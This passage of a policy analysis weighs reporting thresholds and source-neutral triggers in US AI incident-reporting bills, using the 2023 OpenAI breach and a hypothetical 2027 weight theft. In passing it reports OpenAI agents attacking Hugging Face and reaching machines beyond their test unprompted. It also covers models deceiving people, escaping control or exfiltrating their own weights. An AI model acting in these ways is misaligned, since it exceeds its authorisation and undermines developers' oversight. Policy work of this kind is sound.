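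The FRONTIER Act covers unauthorised "modification" of weights. A court could rule either way on whether this includes training on poisoned data, because the weights change as the attacker wanted, but the developer makes the change with full authority. The sponsors were probably not thinking of this case, since the definition in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) omits modification.

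The AI Incident Reporting Act does better because it covers evidence that weights have been "materially compromised", and a hidden flaw planted through training data fits those words well. If an outside researcher warned the developer just before training began, the episode might even count as a near miss.

A developer should have to report data poisoning when it has confirmed or reasonably suspects that a model's behaviour has changed as a result. An attempt alone should not be reportable, because anyone can put a misleading page on the internet, and a developer that collects billions of pages will collect some misleading ones.

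**Stolen customer keys.** These thefts are common and mostly small. If a thief runs up a customer's bill, the customer can report it to the police, and if the key exposed personal data, privacy laws already apply. A federal AI office would learn very little from each case but more from a pattern, such as one group using dozens of stolen keys to attack hospitals. Such patterns also belong in a periodic summary. But trying to use a stolen key that opens a route to the model's weights should immediately count as a credible attempt.

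**Bypassed safeguards.** People get models to break their safety rules every day, often to produce rude text. Neither House bill makes a user's jailbreak reportable in itself. The first category in the AI Incident Reporting Act covers circumventing safeguards, but only when the model itself does it.

The near-miss clause could make some jailbreaks reportable after all. Suppose a researcher gets a model to produce a workable plan for a biological weapon and tells the developer. No harm followed because the researcher didn't intend any, which is one of the bill's examples of a near miss. The developer would then have seven days to report a finding that researchers have so far shared with companies informally. That requirement seems right for a technique that works reliably on the most dangerous topics, but excessive for one that worked once.

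**Use of an unreleased model.** Suppose a developer lets a few vendors test a model that is unusually good at hacking, and intruders get in with one vendor's login. They could use the model for a weekend without stealing its weights. This would harm the developer less than theft of the weights, because the developer can cancel the login on Monday, but over that weekend everyone else would be in about as much danger as if the weights had been stolen.

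The FRONTIER Act covers access to weights, and using a model isn't access to its weights in any ordinary sense. The weekend could arguably count as a loss of control, since the bill doesn't define that term, but the developer could still have switched the model off at any time. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, the best argument for requiring a report is again that the event was a near miss, if the strangers did nothing harmful. Neither answer is satisfactory for an event that officials would obviously want to hear about. The simplest fix is to extend "unauthorised access" to any frontier model that its developer has deliberately kept from general use.

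### How many reports would arrive

The main objection to low thresholds is that officials would receive more reports than they could handle. Companies pressed this objection hardest against CIRCIA. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*, a law firm's alert, records commenters' warnings of a "flood" of low-impact reports. The commenters have an interest in reporting less, and the law firm helped lobby CISA on the rule. But CISA took the complaint seriously enough to ask in February 2026 for examples of incidents that should not qualify.

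In its 2024 proposal, CISA estimated that the rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, which would send roughly 210,000 reports through 2033. That averages less than one report per organisation over the whole period, but so many organisations are covered that the total would be tens of thousands of reports a year once the rule is running.

A law limited to frontier developers would produce a manageable number of reports. If 15 developers, the most that the EU code's drafters expected to cover, each reported two credible attempts or near misses every week, which seems high, one office would receive about 1,560 reports a year. A few dozen specialists could read them all. Concern about too many reports is therefore a good reason to exempt companies that only use chatbots from a near-miss rule, but not the few that train the most capable models.

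The public could file more reports than developers do. Under the FRONTIER Act, anyone could report a critical safety incident, and many people would presumably use this option to complain about a chatbot. The drafters seem to have foreseen this, because the responsible official must review every report from a developer but only "may" review those from the public.

Evidence from other industries points more towards too few reports than too many. Wei and Heim describe NASA's voluntary railway scheme and state breach laws that exempted encrypted data. Neither is closely related to AI, but they suggest that an optional scheme or a narrow definition can miss important reports, a risk that applies particularly to the Senate bill.

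An incident can go unreported because staff fail to recognise it, as well as because someone conceals it. When OpenAI's staff let the hacking test behind the June alert continue, they had not recognised that there was anything to report. A threshold based on visible facts, such as "an agent reached a machine outside its test", would help with this more than one based on how much risk had increased, because the engineer on call can check visible facts in minutes.

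In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) blames the testing failures at OpenAI and Anthropic on faulty test environments that long-established security standards would have prevented. Thallam also considers a developer's belief that its model is a remarkable threat impossible to prove or refute beforehand. If Thallam is right, that is another reason to base the trigger on plain facts and as little as possible on the developer's opinion of its own model. The case for near-miss reports would also be stronger, since other companies can check for a badly configured test environment once they hear of one.

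### Low thresholds with short reports

Supporters of a low threshold can answer the complaint about burden by proposing a shorter report. Much of the burden comes from long forms and from lawyers checking every sentence. A first notice of a credible attempt could fit on one page, giving the time, the method, what the attacker reached, whether the attack is still going on and whom to call. Officials would ask for more only when the attempt looked serious or matched another company's notice. Matching records connected OpenAI with the Hugging Face breach.

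The AI Incident Reporting Act follows this approach only in part. It allows for incomplete facts and later supplements, but it also requires "a detailed description" within seven days, whether the event was a near miss or a completed theft. The FRONTIER Act requires a shorter report but sets a higher threshold for reporting. A better bill would combine the FRONTIER Act's shorter report with the AI Incident Reporting Act's wider list of events.

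A company's lawyers will also want to know who can use a report against it, and the U.S. House of Representatives bill on AI incidents gives developers broad protection. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that sent it. No federal, state or local government could use the information in it to regulate that developer or take enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty. A plaintiff or prosecutor who found the same facts independently could still use them.

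That protection suits a low threshold, but it may go too far for completed thefts. If a developer reported that it had left its weights unprotected, a regulator with no other evidence could not order it to improve its security based on that report, unless the order fell within the bill's exception for preventing a risk to national security or public safety. The FRONTIER Act's reporting section protects developers too little. It restricts who may see reports but doesn't bar their use against the developer, and state attorneys general who opt in would receive the reports and could sue. A developer might accept those terms for a theft it can't hide, but it would be strongly tempted to call a near miss something else if nobody outside the company knew about it.

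Officials can miss a serious report among routine ones even if only 30 arrive a week. Each report also describes a weakness at a company whose models thieves want, so a larger collection of reports is a more attractive target. These two risks are a better argument for officials who fear receiving too many reports than the number alone. They are also reasons to sort reports by urgency and to leave technical details out of the first notice.

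The most workable arrangement is probably to apply the 72-hour deadline to unauthorised access to weights or to a deliberately restricted model. Credible attempts can be reported within a week, in a single page. Near misses, distillation campaigns and patterns of stolen keys can go into a quarterly summary, unless one of them reveals a danger that other companies face now.

Legislators are likely to set some of these thresholds wrong, and one that is too low is easier to correct than one that is too high. An office can see which kinds of reports are useless and stop asking for them, but it has no way of knowing what it missed in reports it never received. That favours starting low. Because agencies tend to keep reporting requirements, Congress could let the duty to report attempts and near misses expire after three years unless the office can show what it learned from them.

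## Deciding whether the source of a breach should matter

After legislators decide how serious an attack must be to require a report, they still have to decide whether it matters who or what caused it. A source-neutral rule requires a developer to report every breach that meets the severity threshold, whether the cause is a foreign intelligence service, an employee, a supplier's mistake or an AI agent. A rule with a source condition limits reporting to breaches from sources the law names, such as foreign states or malicious outsiders. Source conditions are rare in legislation, but OpenAI seems to have applied one informally in 2023, when it decided whom to tell about a break-in.

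### Who has argued for each rule

Among recent American bills, the U.S. Senate's *Cyber Incident Notification Act of 2021* came closest to making the source of a breach a condition for reporting it. Senator Mark Warner introduced the bill with 14 colleagues, but it never became law. It would have required federal contractors, operators of critical infrastructure and some others to notify CISA within 24 hours of confirming an intrusion. CISA would have defined which intrusions counted, but the definition had to include any intrusion that "involves or is assessed to involve" a nation-state, a transnational organised crime group or an advanced persistent threat actor (a skilled group that can stay hidden in a network for months).

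The bill also covered an intrusion by anyone if it could demonstrably harm national security, the economy or public health, among other things. A state's hackers would therefore have triggered a report even if they did no damage, while a student would have triggered one only if the intrusion could cause serious harm.

Warner's speech in the Congressional Record (2021) cites the SolarWinds breach, in which attackers used a software supplier's updates to get into government agencies and companies. The breach helps explain the clause on nation-states, but it also shows that the clause can be hard to apply, because official attribution can take months. Security firms suspected a state within days of the discovery in December 2020, but the White House didn't formally blame Russia's foreign intelligence service until April 2021.

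CISA's proposed rule under CIRCIA, which Congress passed in 2022, mostly applies regardless of an incident's cause. Companies have tried hard to narrow the rule in other ways. Fein and colleagues describe speakers at CISA's June 2026 meetings who objected to covering companies based on size alone. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* describes earlier complaints about the number of companies covered, low-impact reports and overlapping laws. In testimony to a House subcommittee, Miller (2021) asked for at least 72 hours to report, confidentiality and limits on reporting. None of these accounts mentions a request to limit reports to foreign or malicious attackers. Companies may not want a rule that makes them identify the attacker before they know whether the law applies.

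Writers on AI incidents mostly favour neutral triggers too, though few discuss the choice directly. Arnold and Llerena want model theft to be reportable even when it does no harm. They would choose the triggers that would most change the government's understanding of the risks, and by that test a report is more valuable when the attacker is unexpected. In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed a voluntary national reporting hub where people filing a report would state whether the incident happened "organically" or through intentional misuse. The answer would not affect whether the hub accepted the report.

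Few people, if any, therefore publicly defend a rule that covers only attacks by foreign states. It is still worth considering, because a company applies much the same rule whenever it asks whether a breach is really a matter for the government.

### The 2023 breach at OpenAI

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker didn't reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. Two people familiar with the breach described it anonymously to The New York Times, whose article the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted in full as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024).

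OpenAI's executives told the staff at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board. They didn't tell the public because, according to the two people, the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. Nor did they think national security was at stake, since in their view the culprit was a private person and had "no known ties" to any foreign state. OpenAI didn't tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. The article implies that this was because of what the executives believed about the hacker.

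The public learned of this on 4 July 2024, more than a year later. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, had already alluded to the breach on a podcast. While at the company, he had sent the board a memo arguing that it was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024. He called the dismissal politically motivated. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) cites a report that the company accused him of leaking information to journalists. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to the dismissal and said it had dealt with the breach and told its board before he joined.

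The Center for AI Policy's *OpenAI's Undisclosed Security Breach* (2024) argued that if one individual could breach OpenAI, better-funded states could too, and called for mandatory breach notification. OpenAI employees also worried about states getting in, according to GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn’t tell us*. This is a good reason to report a breach by a lone hacker, because officials who know about a weakness can check whether anyone more dangerous has used it. But the Center overstated the risk in calling the theft of cutting-edge AI "only a matter of time", since the hacker had got into a discussion forum and not the systems that held the models.

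OpenAI's decision looks more reasonable by the standards of its time. Even in June 2024, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told the Times that her company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful in someone else's hands. The decision's weak point is the executives' belief about the hacker. They may have had good evidence for it, but the public account doesn't include any. "No known ties" describes only what OpenAI had found. The FBI could have compared the hacker's methods and addresses with those in its other cases, which OpenAI couldn't do.

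However, a source-neutral rule might not have changed the outcome. The hacker took conversations about design, and the FRONTIER Act covers only model weights. The AI Incident Reporting Act would apply only if the conversations were enough to reproduce a model, which is unlikely. CISA's proposed rule would fit better if the loss of confidentiality was substantial. A law meant to require reports of breaches like this one would have to cover stolen design secrets and apply regardless of who stole them.

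### What a source condition would miss

Stolen model weights work equally well for anyone who has them. RAND, a research organisation, calls weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work and says an attacker could exploit them directly. NTIA, a US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, says people with direct access to a model's weights can remove its safety features. It adds that others may struggle to monitor this unless the person uploads the altered model publicly.

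A thief's resources should affect how officials respond to the theft of a frontier model, but they are a poor reason not to report it. Defenders of a source condition can fairly point out that a government with its own data centres can run the model for thousands of users, while a former employee with a laptop can't run it at all. But the former employee can sell a copy in an afternoon, and how widely the model can be used then depends on the buyer's resources.

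A bigger problem is that identifying the attacker takes time. Kuehn (2023) explains that investigators seldom catch attackers in the act, so they reconstruct the attack afterwards from the traces it left and compare its methods with those of known groups. Hugging Face needed about a week to learn whose models had attacked it, even with help from the company responsible.

Suppose that frontier developers suffer 20 reportable breaches a year, that states are behind 8 of them, and that victims identify the state within 72 hours in 2 of those 8. These numbers are invented because nobody has good ones. A state-only rule would then produce 2 reports within 72 hours, and officials would not hear in time about the other 6 state-backed breaches. If victims identified the state in time twice as often, the total would rise only to 4.

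The obvious fix is to require a report when the victim suspects a state was involved, as the 2021 bill did with the phrase "assessed to involve". Suppose victims suspect a state in 6 of the 8 state-backed cases and, wrongly, in 4 of the other 12.

| Rule | Reports within 72 hours | State-backed breaches among them |
|---|---|---|
| State identified | 2 | 2 |
| State suspected | 10 | 6 |
| Source-neutral | 20 | 8 |

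Requiring a report when a company suspects who the attacker is would clearly be better than requiring one only when it has identified the attacker. But the duty would then depend on how suspicious the company's staff are, and officials would miss two state-backed thefts to avoid ten short reports a year.

A source condition also rewards companies for not investigating. Tracing an attacker costs money, and under a state-only rule, finding that a state was responsible would bring a legal duty to report and probably a bad headline. A company that stopped at "unknown person, rented server" would avoid both, and could rebuild the machines and close the case without lying. The 2021 bill set a maximum penalty of 0.5% of the previous year's revenue for each day of a violation, which is $50 million a day for a company with $10 billion in revenue. Because the bill's 24-hour reporting period started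 at "confirmation", a company would have had a strong reason to avoid confirming anything.

A law could address this by also requiring a reasonable investigation. Officials would then have to judge whether a company had done enough to investigate a breach it never reported to them.

Governments are better placed than companies to work out who was responsible for an attack, and the 2021 bill reflected this. Companies would have supplied addresses, samples of malicious software and other identifying evidence, and officials could have searched intelligence and police files for a match. Given that arrangement, it makes little sense to require a report only once the company has worked out who the attacker was. Arnold and Llerena make the same complaint about the state AI laws, arguing that a report should produce information that nobody has yet.

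Officials can't count on learning about unreported attacks some other way. An FBI official, Vorndran, told Congress in 2021 that the bureau believed it detected only about 20% of cyber intrusions in the United States, according to Government Technology. That figure is uncertain because it depends on a guess about how many intrusions went undetected, and Vorndran was arguing for more reports. But even if the true figure were twice as high, the FBI would be missing most intrusions.

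### Reasons to treat some sources differently

The most practical objection to a rule that ignores the source of a breach is that agencies have limited staff. Morrison Foerster's *CISA's Very Broad Proposed Rule for "Critical Infrastructure" Entities* predicts far more reports under CIRCIA than the 210,000 that CISA expected. If officials can't read every report, they might as well start with those about attacks by foreign governments.

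As with low thresholds, frontier developers would file too few reports for this objection to matter much. In the example above, a neutral rule produces 18 more reports a year than the strict state-only rule. If an official spent three working days on each, the extra work would take 54 days, about a quarter of one person's working year. Croxton and colleagues estimated that even their much broader hub would cost $10 million to $25 million a year, compared with $73.9 million in 2024 funding for CIRCIA. The objection is more serious for a law that covers every large hospital and bank. Even there, it is better to limit reports by company size and breach severity than by source, because a company usually knows its own size on the first day and can often estimate the damage.

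Some agencies also have a limited remit, which affects who should receive the reports. The National Security Agency deals largely with foreign threats, and many people would rightly object to its collecting files on disgruntled American contractors. A civilian office can avoid this problem by taking all the reports, whatever the source of the breach, and passing on only those that seem to involve a foreign power. The U.S. House of Representatives bill on AI incidents already works roughly this way, since it lets the Secretary of Commerce share reports with intelligence and law enforcement agencies where appropriate.

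Authorised testing needs an exception. Developers pay specialists to break into their systems, and they would do so less often if they had to report every success to the government. The exception in CISA's proposal, which JD Supra summarises, depends on the owner's permission and not on the kind of person involved, so it would not cover a break-in by the same specialist without permission.

Reporting rules need more careful wording for tests of AI models. The AI Incident Reporting Act exempts a model's attempts to deceive people or escape control only if a test designed to elicit the behaviour was its sole cause, the model wasn't in production use, and the behaviour doesn't indicate that the model would act similarly in production. The last condition is sensible, though developers will often be unsure whether it is met. The exemption doesn't cover the bill's separate category for weights,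 so a model's attempt to send its own weights out of the test environment would still be reportable.

It is harder to decide whether reports of honest accidents should be compulsory. If an employee publishes a model's weights by mistake, a compulsory report may feel like an accusation, and colleagues may hide the next mistake. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary reporting programmes run by the US aviation regulator for pilots, technicians, air traffic controllers and others.

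When a company accidentally publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloaded them before the company took them down still has a copy, just as after a theft. It is better to count the accident as a reportable breach and protect the employee who caused it. The report needn't name the employee, and a regulator could agree not to base a fine on a prompt report. If the logs show that nobody downloaded the file, the company can treat the event as a near miss.

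Government access is the most awkward case. A court may order a developer to hand over data and keep quiet about it, and the law should not then punish the developer for its silence. CIRCIA mostly avoids this problem because a cyber incident must happen "without lawful authority", as Jenner & Block note. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, is less clear. It excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, but its reporting trigger for model weights uses the word "unauthorized" without specifying whose authorisation counts.

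An intelligence agency might also break in secretly. The developer would see an unknown intruder and couldn't tell that the operation was lawful, so a neutral rule would make it report its own government. Still, a confidential report to a federal office is probably the least damaging way for the operation to come to light. Officials could check with their colleagues and handle the matter quietly, whereas a developer that didn't report might hire a security firm that publishes what it finds. The 2021 bill would have required CISA's reporting system to accept classified submissions, which could help. A developer should be exempt only when it knows the access was lawful.

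This doesn't help when the access is secret and the report goes abroad. A source-neutral European rule could require an American developer to tell European officials about an intrusion that turned out to be the work of an American agency. The US government would strongly dislike that, while many Europeans would consider such disclosure a good reason to have the rule.

### Rules between the two positions

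The simplest compromise is to require a report regardless of who the attacker is, and to include a field for the suspected attacker on the form. The AI Incident Reporting Act does this for model weights. The FRONTIER Act also requires reports regardless of the attacker but has no such field, although the Commerce Department could add one by regulation. The department should do so, because a company's weak suspicion may match something the FBI already knows. The field should accept "unknown" and let the company state its level of confidence.

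It also needs suitable categories. Croxton and colleagues suggest choosing between organic incidents and intentional misuse. That works for a software fault or a criminal, but not well for OpenAI's agents, which attacked Hugging Face although nobody had told them to.

If a legislator wants suspected state attacks handled faster, it is better to give every company the same deadline and have officials open those cases first. A shorter deadline for suspected state attacks would give a company that wants more time a reason not to suspect a state. If some reports must come faster, an imminent risk of harm, which the AI Incident Reporting Act uses, is a better test than a suspected state, because a company can usually judge the risk before it can identify the attacker.

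Either design can include an exemption for authorised testing. The table compares how these rules apply to a theft of weights that meets the harm threshold.

| Rule | Insider | Supplier | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign states only | Only if working for a state | Only if a state used the supplier to get in | Only if a state directed it |
| Malicious outsiders only | No, though a former contractor is arguable | Attacks through the supplier count; its mistakes don't | Doubtful, since there may be no malice |
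| 2021 Senate bill | Yes, if it could cause serious harm | Same, if it counts as an intrusion | Same |
| Neutral trigger with an actor field | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neutral trigger, suspected state attacks handled first | Yes; handled first if a state may be involved | Same | Same |
| Neutral trigger, authorised tests exempt | Yes, unless the owner asked for the test | Same | Yes, once it goes beyond the test |

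A further question is whether suppliers should have to report attacks they know about on other companies. The US Senate bill of 2021 would have covered firms that respond to security incidents and required CISA to decide whether a company must report an intrusion it knows about that doesn't directly affect its own network. A second report can be useful even when the victim has already sent one. Wei and Heim cite a study of aircraft collisions with wildlife, in which staff of the US air traffic service supplied 7% of the reports in the regulator's database and added information to another 7%. A cloud company's record of where stolen weights went could similarly help officials who have only the developer's account.

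AI agents are the clearest argument against a list of named attackers. An agent that acts without instructions is neither a state nor a criminal group, and someone drafting such a list in 2021 could hardly have been expected to include one. A developer might also treat an attack by its own model as a private matter, much as OpenAI treated the lone hacker. In a 2026 letter to OpenAI, the Office of Rep. Casar listed questions the company had not answered about an incident involving its models. One was whether OpenAI had shared any information with law enforcement or a government agency. According to the letter, the company's reply did not name any.

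### The change of suspect on day 10

In the hypothetical theft, the developer suspects a foreign group from the first days and begins to suspect a former contractor on Wednesday 10 February 2027. The weights have been stolen in either case. Suppose each rule applies in turn, and the developer has 72 hours to report under every rule except the 2021 bill.

If the law required a report only after the company had identified a state as the source, the company would never have to report. If suspicion were enough, the company would have to report once it suspected the foreign group, but the reason for the report would disappear on day 10. The company could then argue that it owed officials no further updates, even though it had just learned the thief's probable name. A rule about malicious outsiders would lead to an argument over whether someone who no longer works for the company but uses a contractor's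 login is an outsider.

The 2021 bill would have worked much better. The theft of a frontier model could harm national security, so the first notice would have been due at 09:00 on Tuesday 2 February, whoever the thief was. The company would then have had 72 hours, until Saturday 13 February, to report what it learned on day 10.

With a source-neutral trigger, the company reports by 09:00 on Thursday 4 February and lists the foreign group as a low-confidence suspicion. On day 10 it corrects that entry, and nothing else about its duty changes. If officials handle suspected state attacks first, they will have spent about a week treating an ordinary theft as a possible foreign operation. They shouldn't lower the case's priority too quickly, since the contractor may have sold a copy to a foreign buyer. An exemption for authorised testing wouldn't apply even if the developer had once hired the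 contractor to do such testing, because the permission ended with the job.

The developer could also have suspected the contractor first and received evidence of a foreign state on day 10. Under a state-only rule, the 72 hours would then start on 10 February. Officials might not hear of the theft until 13 February, 12 days after the developer discovered it, and by then the companies that rented out the three servers might have deleted their logs.
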